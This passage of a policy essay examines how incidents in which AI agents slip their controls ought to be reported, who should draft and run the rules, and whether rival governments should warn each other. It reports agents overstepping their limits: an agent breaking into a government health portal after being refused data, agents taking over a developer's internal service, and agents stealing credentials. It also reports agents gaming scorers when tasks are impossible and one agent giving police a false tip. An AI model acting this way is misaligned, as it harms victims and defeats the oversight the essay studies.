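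A mistaken private warning also does less harm than a late one. If OpenAI had been wrong about the Medicare portal in August, Services Australia's staff would have wasted perhaps a day or two checking a server that had nothing wrong with it. The case for waiting is much stronger with public announcements, because a mistaken claim about health records could frighten millions of people.

#### Public alerts also reach attackers

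Attackers began looking for servers vulnerable to Heartbleed within two days of its public announcement, and researchers found no evidence of large-scale attacks before then. An alert that identifies a flaw before it is fixed can therefore lead to the attacks it was meant to prevent. This is a reason to warn the system's owner early and the public later, but not to keep the flaw secret indefinitely, because attackers may find it on their own.

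By this standard, Australian officials were right not to announce the Medicare breach on the day they read OpenAI's email. It is harder to judge whether they needed to wait until 24 September. Once the portal was safe, the remaining reasons not to announce the breach were mostly investigative and political.

#### Duplicate reports

A 2023 Department of Homeland Security review counted 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents, spread across 22 agencies. AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility can therefore have to report the same incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The people who write these reports are often also working to remove the intruder.

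The US government keeps adding reporting duties. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) reports that federal contractors who handle certain sensitive information will soon have to report breaches within 72 hours. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting CIRCIA around existing rules (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

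AI developers could soon have the same complaint. From January, a serious enough incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU AI Office, while the Super Intelligence Force expects to be told immediately. None of these reports replaces a warning to the victim. Governments could agree on one short form for the first notice, even if they still disagree about what the final report should contain. A company could then fill it in once and spend the rest of the first day stopping its agents.

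### Where the comparison with cyberattacks fails

Cyber laws generally put the duty to report on the victim, as NIS2 and CIRCIA do, or on the maker of the flawed product, as the Cyber Resilience Act does. In a control incident, the AI system causes the problem, and its developer may be the only one who knows about it. If NIS2 had applied to Services Australia, the agency's 24 hours to report would have started only when it learned of the breach, probably after OpenAI's email. Extending these laws to AI without changing who must report would not have shortened OpenAI's month of silence, so the first duty to report has to fall on the company whose agent did the damage.

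The forms do not fit AI incidents well either. According to Mascellino, CISA's new reporting form has questions about malicious software, hacking methods, tricks played on staff and insider threats, and uses a catalogue of adversary behaviour called MITRE ATT&CK to describe activity. The form would suit Hugging Face quite well, because an agent that steals credentials leaves much the same traces as a human thief. It would be less useful to OpenAI, which needs to report what task the agent was doing and how it got onto the open internet.

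The Medicare email also had two problems behind it. The portal had a flaw, which Services Australia could fix, and OpenAI had an agent that broke into government servers when it could not get the data it was seeking. A notice to the portal's owner about the flaw and another to Australia's AI Safety Institute about the agent would have worked better than a single notice that read like a bug report.

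#### Alerts without a patch

The second of those notices could not have ended with an instruction to install an update. CISA adds a flaw to its exploited list only if defenders have a clear action to take, but much agent behaviour has no lasting fix yet. OpenAI's fixes in early July, for example, lasted only a day once testing resumed.

A warned developer can still act. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to let agents reach only an approved list of network addresses where possible, discard computing environments after a single use, restrict communication between agents, and check containment before resuming work. An alert could name whichever of these measures would have stopped the latest escape. Developers could also pause one type of test for a week, which is crude but may be the closest thing to a patch on the first day.

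It is also hard to say what a shared identifier would refer to. A CVE number refers to a flaw in particular versions of a product, and a tester can usually confirm the flaw by triggering it. An AI agent, however, may attack a scoring system in one run and behave well in the next hundred. MITRE's separate catalogue of common *types* of weakness may be a better example to follow. Programmers use it to describe mistakes that recur in many products. "Attacks the scorer when the task is impossible" could have its own number, and reports from several developers under that number would suggest a problem with how the industry trains agents.

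A warning about how AI agents behave also needs less secrecy than the details of a security hole. Details of the hole in the Medicare portal could have helped criminals, so publication had to wait for the repair. A warning that agents refused by one health site may break into another gives criminals almost nothing to use. Publishing exactly how agents fooled a scorer carries some risk, since later models might learn the trick, but developers can share those details privately. A government could therefore send other developers a short description of the behaviour on the first day, before the owner of the affected server has responded.

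## Who should draft and run the system

Someone must be responsible for sending developers a short warning on the first day, and must have a rule for when to send it. For now, as Fischer and Presta observe, companies decide how, when and what to report. AI specialists, legislatures and the White House can each make a good case for taking over some of those decisions. They disagree partly because the system involves several jobs that people discuss as one.

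### Five decisions

Anyone setting up an alert system has to make at least five decisions, and most of them depend on both facts about AI agents and judgements about what matters.

| Decision | Technical part | Choice of value | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident | Which events show up in logs, and which tend to come before worse ones | How much risk to outsiders justifies a legal duty | Both |
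| How to score severity | What the agent reached, how far it spread and whether it could happen again | How to weigh different kinds of harm against each other | Both |
| What penalties follow | How large a fine would have to be to change a company's behaviour | How much blame a company deserves, and what it owes to victims | Value |
| Who sees the reports | Which details would help an attacker | How to balance trade secrets and candour against the public's right to know | Mostly value |
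| Who triggers an alert, and when | How likely the danger is, and who is exposed to it | How many false alarms are acceptable | Both |

Severity scoring may require more than engineering expertise. Suppose engineers rate each incident on two scales, one for how much control an agent gained over a computer system and one for how much the incident affected people outside the company. The scores below are invented.

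| | Control gained | Effect on outsiders | Total if control counts double | Total if effect on outsiders counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's internal service | 5 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude sends police a false murder tip | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Engineers are the right people to judge that the takeover scores 5 for control and the tip scores 1. But they are not trained to decide which scale should count for more, and which of the two ranks higher depends on that decision.

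Deciding when to send an alert has the same mixture. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, B the harm that a timely alert would prevent, and C the cost of a false alarm. An official should send the alert when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

If a timely alert would prevent $9 million of harm and a false alarm would cost $1 million, the official should act on a 10% chance that the danger is real. Analysts can estimate that chance. But the cost of a false alarm might include frightened patients, an innocent company's reputation or a minister's embarrassment, and somebody has to decide which of these count. An official who privately adds $8 million for embarrassment will wait until the chance reaches 50%.

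### The case for specialists

The argument for letting specialists write the rules has three premises:

1. A reporting threshold works only if staff can apply it quickly to what they see in their logs, and if it catches the events that tend to lead to serious failures.
2. Nobody can write such a threshold without knowing how developers train and monitor agents, and how agents get round controls.
3. Few legislators or senior officials know these things.

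If all three are true, specialists should at least write the definition of an incident. The October guidance on control incidents is the best American evidence for this. Three technical bodies wrote it: CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI; the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center; and CISA. They built on cybersecurity standards that NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, already maintained. Their definition covers an agent that takes over part of its developer's own network, while California's usually does not. NIST, NSA and CISA also expect new technical solutions to keep changing how companies carry out the practices in the guidance. Specialists can update guidance to reflect those changes much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

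Specialists who know how agents fail do not necessarily know how much risk strangers should have to bear, but they could still do the drafting and leave that choice to an elected body. They could write three workable thresholds and estimate how many reports each would have produced in 2026, and the elected body could pick one. This would work well for the definition of an incident but less well for penalties, which need little technical drafting.

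Specialists may not know enough either. The three agencies, for instance, have yet to produce a severity score. But that uncertainty is a better argument for rules that specialists have to review every year than for letting people who know less fix the details in law.

#### How Europe used independent chairs

The EU combined expert drafting with a law that elected politicians had already passed. The AI Act imposed the duty to report serious incidents and required the AI Office to help draw up a code of practice on how to comply. In September 2024 the Office named 13 independent experts to chair the drafting groups, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped invent modern deep learning. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, campaign groups and others signed up to take part.

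The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, collected comments on each, and released the final text in July 2025. The Commission and the member states then assessed the code and accepted it as an adequate way to comply with the Act. The experts had turned the Act's phrase "without undue delay" into specific deadlines, and elected governments could have rejected the code.

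The process had weaknesses. The code came out about two months after its legal deadline. Companies that build general-purpose models had their own workshops with the chairs, which campaigners such as Corporate Europe Observatory criticised as privileged access. Expert authors could make the rules clearer but could not make anyone adopt them, because signing is voluntary, and Meta refused.

### The case for legislatures

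A reporting rule forces private companies to report incidents, usually under threat of a penalty. It also determines how much the public may learn about the dangers those companies create. In a democracy, voters should be able to remove the people who make such decisions, and they cannot remove a panel of experts or a company's board. An elected body should therefore make these decisions, or at least give clear instructions to whoever does.

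California is a good test because it used experts and legislators in turn. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of what the state should do instead. Their group published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and finished *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. The report recommended requiring developers to report harmful events and letting users report them voluntarily.

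Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written the vetoed bill, then expanded SB 53 to include incident reporting. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a little over three months after the final report. Legislatures can therefore act within months, especially when somebody has already done the technical work in public.

The resulting law, SB 53, was legitimate but did not work very well. It includes the two kinds of reporting that the experts wanted, from developers and from the public, but its threshold was too high to cover the Hugging Face breach. The legislators do not deserve all the blame, because neither they nor the experts had the events of 2026 to learn from. The legislators' more avoidable mistake was to leave the definition of an incident out of the law's annual review. A legislature that writes a technical threshold into a statute should assume that it got something wrong and assign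 someone to propose corrections.

Because the president is also elected, he has a strong claim to direct federal agencies. But he generally needs a statute to impose a new duty on private companies, and Congress has passed none that clearly requires them to report AI incidents. When the Super Intelligence Force called disclosure an obligation in October, it relied more on the administration's influence over the companies than on any specific law, so a later president could quickly drop the demand.

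#### Secret rules and secret reports

Elected bodies also have to choose between openness and trade secrecy. Companies have good reasons to keep parts of an incident report private, since these may reveal how they train their models or where their defences are weak. Those reasons do not apply to the rules, because a definition of an incident contains no trade secrets. People also need to be able to read a threshold to judge whether it is too high.

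The administration has kept the rules of its framework for testing new models secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write the framework by 1 August. It was to define which models qualified for government review, and developers could submit those models up to 30 days before release. A White House official told Semafor that the framework was finished on time, though Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. According to Fortune (2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms went to Washington in August to go over a draft, and only a select group of companies that might take part would know the details.

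Some secrecy is sensible. If the government published its test questions, developers could train their models to pass, and questions about biological weapons might be dangerous in themselves. Neither risk justifies hiding which models qualify or what happens to one that fails. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to opt in, so the secrecy causes trouble for industry as well as the public. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

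If officials did not publish the incident protocol, a small developer might learn what it should have reported only after getting into trouble for not reporting it. Publishing the protocol while keeping most individual reports confidential would avoid this.

### The case for the executive

The argument for putting the executive in charge is about speed and power:

1. Agents can move from one organisation's computers to another's within days, and sometimes faster.
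2. Containing them may mean getting information from a reluctant company and immediately warning hospitals, power companies or other governments.
3. Legislatures cannot act that quickly, and independent experts cannot make anyone cooperate.

These premises make a good case for the executive running the emergency desk. They don't show that it should also define what counts as an incident, because writing that definition isn't urgent.

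#### What the Force can do

The argument also assumes that the executive has the necessary powers. The president gave the Force a broad job, which Stan describes as coordinating the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. At its first formal meeting, the Force divided some of the work among three committees, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026):

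- Emil Michael leads on reporting and response.
- Scott Kupor leads on critical infrastructure.
- Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, leads on law enforcement and responsibility.

Jay Clayton, the Force's chair, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will run a separate group on the White House Accord. The Force gives its members no new legal powers, so its main contribution is to bring them together.

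Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would enforce the law against any wrongdoing by AI companies. The FTC can order a company to hand over documents and answer questions, which helps it investigate an incident afterwards. This power is less useful on the first day, because officials have to know about an incident before they can ask about it. The FTC would also find it difficult to punish a company for silence alone. It can act against companies that deceive the public, so it would have a better case against a developer that had promised to disclose incidents and then hidden one. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment, so the FTC may have more to enforce against OpenAI than against a company that has promised nothing.

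Michael has vowed to use more forceful measures, including export controls and other executive powers, against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to an interview described in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Developers have reason to take this seriously. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

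That episode supports the claim that the executive can act fast, but it is also a reason to want written rules. The threat could persuade a company to report, but if nobody has defined what it must report and by when, the company cannot know what counts as failing to cooperate. It may report everything, which would bury the important reports, or focus on staying in the executive's favour.

#### Emil Michael's protocol

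Choosing Michael to design the reporting system has advantages. He is a senior official who can draw on his department, including the NSA, which helped write the October guidance. As a former Uber executive, he also knows how fast-growing technology companies behave.

However, his relationship with one of the companies is a serious drawback. The Pentagon has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic, arguing that the military and its suppliers cannot rely on a company that might withdraw its technology because of its views on AI safety. Anthropic replies that it cannot control its models once they are running in classified settings. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that at a hearing in the case, a federal appeals judge criticised a memo in which Michael had accused the company of bad motives, and said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness".

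A judge's remark in a hearing is not a ruling, and Michael may well treat Anthropic's reports fairly. But the system depends on companies volunteering embarrassing facts, and Anthropic would be sending them to an official who has written that the company cannot be trusted. The FAA had NASA collect pilots' reports to avoid a similar problem. Michael could still write the protocol if somebody else received the reports.

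Michael described progress on his standards in November, according to Reuters, but by early December the Force had not published any. It is therefore unclear whether he will adopt the technical agencies' definition of a control incident or write a broader one. Hoefer thinks the two efforts cover different issues, but developers would still need to know which form to fill in when an event falls under both.

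### The risk of capture

A public body is *captured* when it comes to serve the people it is supposed to oversee, the politicians who appoint it, or both, at the public's expense. Including experts from industry makes capture by industry more likely. Officials are more vulnerable to political capture if a minister can dismiss them at will.

#### Capture by companies

Few people outside the frontier developers have watched thousands of agents run at once. Anyone drafting rules for such systems will want to consult people who have, but many of them own shares in a developer or hope to work for one. Their advice can do harm even if they are honest, because someone who has spent years handling alerts at a developer may think that an agent taking over an internal server is a routine fault.

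A regulator that trusts a manufacturer too much can put lives at risk, as happened in aviation in the 1970s. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew landed safely. Within weeks, the NTSB's accident investigators recommended changes to the door and the floor, which they had no power to order. The FAA could have ordered the changes, but its head accepted an informal assurance that the manufacturer would deal with the door. In March 1974 the same kind of door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

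The investigators had the expertise and were right about the main point, but their advice failed because the body with the power to act on it had left the matter largely to the company. This is a reason to require AI regulators to respond publicly when an investigator recommends a repair, and to explain any refusal.

Excluding everyone from industry would be a mistake, though, as the Cyber Safety Review Board shows. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members were federal officials and private security experts, some from large technology companies. Critics worried about conflicts of interest. The board also had no power to compel evidence, so it needed companies to cooperate.

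In April 2024 the board nevertheless published a harsh report on Microsoft, whose systems Chinese hackers had used to read senior American officials' email. It concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called the company's security culture inadequate. Members from rival companies may have found it easier to criticise Microsoft than officials who depended on its software. But there are so few frontier AI developers that a rival on an AI panel might be too harsh, or too lenient because its own incident could be next. Members should at least declare their interests and stay out of cases that affect them.

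#### Capture by governments

The government, not industry, stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board. In January 2025, at the start of Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had got deep into American telephone networks and was one of the worst intrusions in American history. The department ended the membership of all its advisory committees at once, so the decision may not have been aimed at this inquiry, but the members still lost their positions before they could report their findings.

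The board's members were easy to dismiss because an executive order had created the board and they had no protected terms. The president could also dissolve the Super Intelligence Force at will, along with any investigator it set up without a statute.

CAISSI is a more immediate worry because it helped write the guidance on control incidents and is one of the bodies companies are supposed to share them with. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly invited the same two men to help manage CAISSI about six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination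 problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House made its AI decisions.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, describes other signs of weakness. The centre hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now standing in as director. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. It has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

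Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that displease the industry. The report contains no example of this, and there is a reasonable case for the new arrangement. A tiny office that nobody listens to does little to protect the public, even if it is independent, and being close to the president might bring it money and attention. CAISSI's engineers might also be able to reach someone with authority within minutes, which would help if an AI agent were loose in a hospital network.

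Other agencies are close to ministers and still keep the public's trust. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. That agency isn't independent either, since it is part of the Transportation Department. But anyone can look up how a car performed, so a minister who wanted to improve a manufacturer's score would have to do it in full view of engineers, journalists and rival carmakers. Reporting to the White House would probably be acceptable for CAISSI if it published its methods and findings, but losing both its distance from the White House and its publications in the same year is much more worrying.

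#### What independence protects

The NTSB has much stronger protection. When Congress created it in 1967, the board relied on the new Department of Transportation for money and administrative support. This was awkward because its investigators often had to criticise the FAA, which belonged to the same department. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the NTSB out of the department. Congress reasoned that an agency could do this work properly only if it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government.

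The NTSB has five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for five-year terms. No more than three can belong to the same party. When the board asks the White House for money, it must send Congress a copy of the request at the same time, so that legislators can see if the president cuts it. The Transportation Department has to reply to the board's recommendations within 90 days, but the board cannot order a repair or fine anybody. This makes it easier for companies to work with and gives them less reason to try to capture it.

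These protections have limits. In May 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, a Democratic member of the board, before Brown's term ended. A statute gives a dismissed member grounds to sue and Congress grounds to object, but it cannot guarantee that a president will not interfere with the board.

This kind of independence suits some of the five decisions better than others. An investigator needs it because the government may be partly at fault, as it was for some of the delay over the Medicare breach. The people who score severity need some of it too, because a minister may be tempted to have an embarrassing incident scored as less severe. But an official on the emergency desk has to be able to call the police, the intelligence agencies and foreign governments, and too much independence would make that harder.

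### Who should make each decision

No single author passes all of these tests. Specialists wrote the best definition, but companies can ignore it. California's legislature imposed a duty but set the threshold too high. The White House has companies' attention but hasn't said precisely what it wants from them. Each group's weaknesses are different enough that the others could make up for some of them.

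A legislature could decide who has to report, what the system is for, the maximum penalty and how much the public may see. It could then tell a technical body to write the definition of an incident and the severity scale, publish drafts, and propose revisions every year. A minister or an elected committee would accept or reject the text but not rewrite it line by line. The EU's code was produced in roughly this way, and the main change would be to make the final version binding. Microsoft recommends a similar division of labour for government testing.

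An emergency desk in the executive would send the alerts, using criteria written beforehand. It would decide in advance roughly how likely a danger must be before it acts, so that nobody has to judge during an emergency how much weight to give potential embarrassment. Afterwards, an independent investigator would review the most serious cases, including the desk's performance. A regulator or court that had no part in collecting the reports would decide on penalties. In Washington, that would mean clearly separating Michael's committee from Ferguson's.

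Critics could object that this system has too many offices for a handful of companies. The Australian government lost days because a message passed slowly between existing offices, and adding more could make such delays worse. A single address for all first notices would prevent much of the delay, provided that its staff forwarded each notice to all the other offices within the hour. A small country could also give most of the work to agencies it already has. Investigation most needs a separate body, because the investigator may have to criticise all the others.

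### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ more in the powers they would give the regulator.

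| Proposal | Sponsor | Distinctive features | What this could mean for incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Developers would keep more say over the safeguards whose failure makes an incident |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval required before release of an advanced model | The regulator could ask about past escapes before approving a model |
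| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Officials might see an escape without waiting for a report; victims could sue more easily |

Requiring approval before release would give a regulator a lot of leverage, but too late to stop breakouts during training and testing. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be much better placed to notice escapes like the first ones in May. They would also be at greater risk of capture, since inspectors who spend every day among a company's engineers may come to see problems as the engineers do. Bank regulators who station examiners inside large banks have the same worry, and moving evaluators between companies every few years would help.

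The same bill's liability provision could work against candour unless Congress also protects some of what companies report.

If the sponsors choose the Commerce Department, the regulator could draw on CAISSI's staff and NIST's experience of writing standards. However, the department's secretary reportedly invited two White House officials to help run CAISSI. To issue a severity rating that the White House disliked, the regulator would need protections like the NTSB's, such as fixed terms and a budget request that Congress can see. It would also need a duty to publish its rules, given what happened to the testing framework.

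None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California, New York and Illinois could keep their reporting duties. A company might then have to satisfy a federal regulator and three states, but the state rules would also provide some protection if the federal body were weak or captured.

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, so Michael's protocol will probably be the first national reporting rule American developers have to work with, whether or not a law ever backs it.

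## Alerts between governments

American officials should learn about failures at American companies through Emil Michael's protocol, once he publishes it. They would still have to decide whether to warn a foreign government. Australia heard about the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and a country on worse terms with American companies might not have heard at all. States already have rules for warning one another about nuclear accidents and epidemics. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI.

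### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Fudan University traces earlier AI talks between the United States and China to a meeting of the two presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls Geneva a mismatch, because the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

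Trump and Xi revived the US-China dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed this in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) but did not mention incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a mechanism for incident notifications during trade talks on 20 September. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), Bessent presented it as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. China's account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not address the proposal.

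China accepted within a week, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. Both governments promise a "bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" in their dialogue, but the Chinese text does not use the term. The difference would matter only if one side later argued that it did not have to report an incident because the model involved was not superintelligent.

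In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that the two sides expected to compare how they test advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that each government would alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. This is the right arrangement because the victim of a breach may not know whose agents were responsible.

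The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent had said in September that officials would discuss the incident channel's protocols in Shenzhen, but neither article mentions the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

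| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Has it agreed to a channel? | Yes | Yes |
| What is the channel for? | Swift notice of a serious incident involving the sender's models | "AI incidents", with no further description |
| What counts as serious? | Not stated; the September proposal covered threats to national security | Not stated |
| Who will staff it? | Not stated | Not stated |
| What must the recipient do? | Not stated | Not stated |

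EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) identified the last three gaps on 17 November, and neither government appears to have filled them since.

Outside experts are cautiously favourable. In *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (ABC News, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group says the mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". The Fudan commentary, written in May, read a guarded official statement as a sign that diplomats on both sides were giving AI priority. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but he expects distrust to get in the way. The experts in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see the most promise in cooperating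 on weaknesses that both countries share, such as poor cybersecurity.

### Why rivals might warn each other

One reason for governments to alert each other is to help contain an incident. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese port's scheduling system, the port's staff could disconnect their machines, but only the developer could stop the agents, list the other systems they had contacted and cancel any accounts they were using. The developer might not know whom to call. Even when warning an allied, English-speaking country about Medicare, OpenAI used an inbox for tip-offs from the public.

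The other reason is that officials could mistake a technical failure for an attack, because the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and no common understanding of how to respond. Christopher LaRoche makes this argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, according to EconoTimes.

Something like this has happened without AI. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an attack by the United States. General Mark Milley, the most senior American military officer, called his counterpart Li Zuocheng on 30 October to tell him that none was coming, and called again in January 2021 after rioters stormed the US Capitol. Nobody knows whether China would have acted on its fears. But Li took the calls, so Milley could correct a belief that the Chinese government had no easy way to check.

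A government that *had* attacked on purpose might also call it an accident, so the recipient has to decide how far to believe the message. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officials know of 100 intrusions by American agents, of which 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate. The United States sends a notice about 90% of the accidents. It also sends a false notice, claiming an accident, about 30% of the deliberate intrusions. Chinese officials would then receive 72 true notices and six false ones, so the chance that an intrusion was deliberate after a notice would be

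6 / (72 + 6) ≈ 8%

They would hear nothing about eight accidents and 14 attacks, so after silence the chance would be 14/22, or about 64%.

| Share of accidents the sender reports | Chance of a deliberate attack after a notice | Chance of a deliberate attack after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 64% |
| 50% | 13% | 26% |
| No channel | – | 20% |

A dependable channel makes a notice more reassuring and silence more alarming. This is a problem for the United States, because officials can report only the accidents they know about. OpenAI did not disclose the Medicare breach for 29 days after recording it. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, and OpenAI had told Washington nothing during that time, Beijing could have taken the American silence as a sign of guilt. The channel with China therefore depends on domestic reporting rules that the United States has not finished.

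### What each side could lose

An alert may reveal a weakness that the recipient can exploit. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of digital products to tell the industry ministry about newly discovered flaws within 48 hours. Microsoft said in 2022 that these rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers stockpile unfixed flaws. When an Alibaba engineer reported the Log4j flaw to Apache in 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. American officials will probably assume that anything they tell Beijing about a vulnerable network will reach Chinese hackers. Chinese officials have similar reasons to be suspicious. The NSA kept a flaw in Windows secret for years, until someone leaked the tool that exploited it and criminals used that tool in the WannaCry attack of 2017.

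How much sensitive information an alert reveals depends on whose computers the AI agent entered. If an American agent breaks into a Chinese network, China mostly learns from the alert about a weakness in its own defences, though it also learns something about what American agents can do. If the same agent breaks into an American power company, alerting China would expose that company and do little to protect anyone in China. Governments could avoid most of this risk by limiting the channel to incidents that have reached the other country or probably will.

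Commercial rivalry is another reason a government may hesitate to send an alert. In the CNBC interview, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Earlier that week the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. If a government admits that its leading company has lost control of some agents, a rival government can use the admission publicly, perhaps to win customers for its own country's models.

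Governments could also abuse alerts. One might send a false alert to see how the other side's defenders react, or answer a genuine one with questions designed to map the sender's networks. Keeping the first notice short would limit what either tactic could reveal, but it would not help if the recipient did not answer.

### Hotlines that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and agreed on one between their defence ministries in 2008. In several crises, American officials have found it hard to get an answer from Chinese officials through any channel.

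| Crisis | American attempt at contact | Response |
|---|---|---|
| NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 7 May 1999 | President Clinton tries to call President Jiang Zemin | Jiang takes a call on 14 May |
| A US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide, 1 April 2001 | The US ambassador telephones Chinese officials | No answer for hours |
| China fears an American attack, October 2020 | Milley calls Li | Li takes the call |
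| The US shoots down a Chinese balloon, 4 February 2023 | The defence secretary asks for a call with his counterpart | China declines |

In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said that the few times the Americans had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

The main problem was political rather than technical. All but the most senior Chinese officials generally need political approval before they say anything in a crisis, so a duty officer may find it safer not to answer. Beijing also withholds contact to show displeasure. After the balloon incident, its defence ministry said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. Chinese strategists have also long suspected that crisis lines encourage American forces to take more risks near China's coast.

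An AI alert may be received better than a call after a collision, because the sender admits a fault and offers useful information. But the recipient may be angry about the intrusion itself, and the embassy bombing led to a week of silence even though the United States called it an accident.

Another worry is that a trade dispute could interrupt the channel. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's Commerce Ministry as saying that the September talks on AI took place under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng meet often, which is useful, but China has suspended talks during disputes before. In August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks. Regular military contacts resumed only after Xi met President Biden in November 2023.

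Washington and Moscow had more success with a system they used every day. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. In 1987 they agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres, which were staffed around the clock and exchanged routine notices about missile launches and inspections. Staff on both sides therefore knew that the link worked and how the other side normally wrote. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly calls for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking".

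A warning can reach a government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to order a nuclear strike. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had passed the notice on to the radar crews. Services Australia's unread email was a much less frightening example of the same problem.

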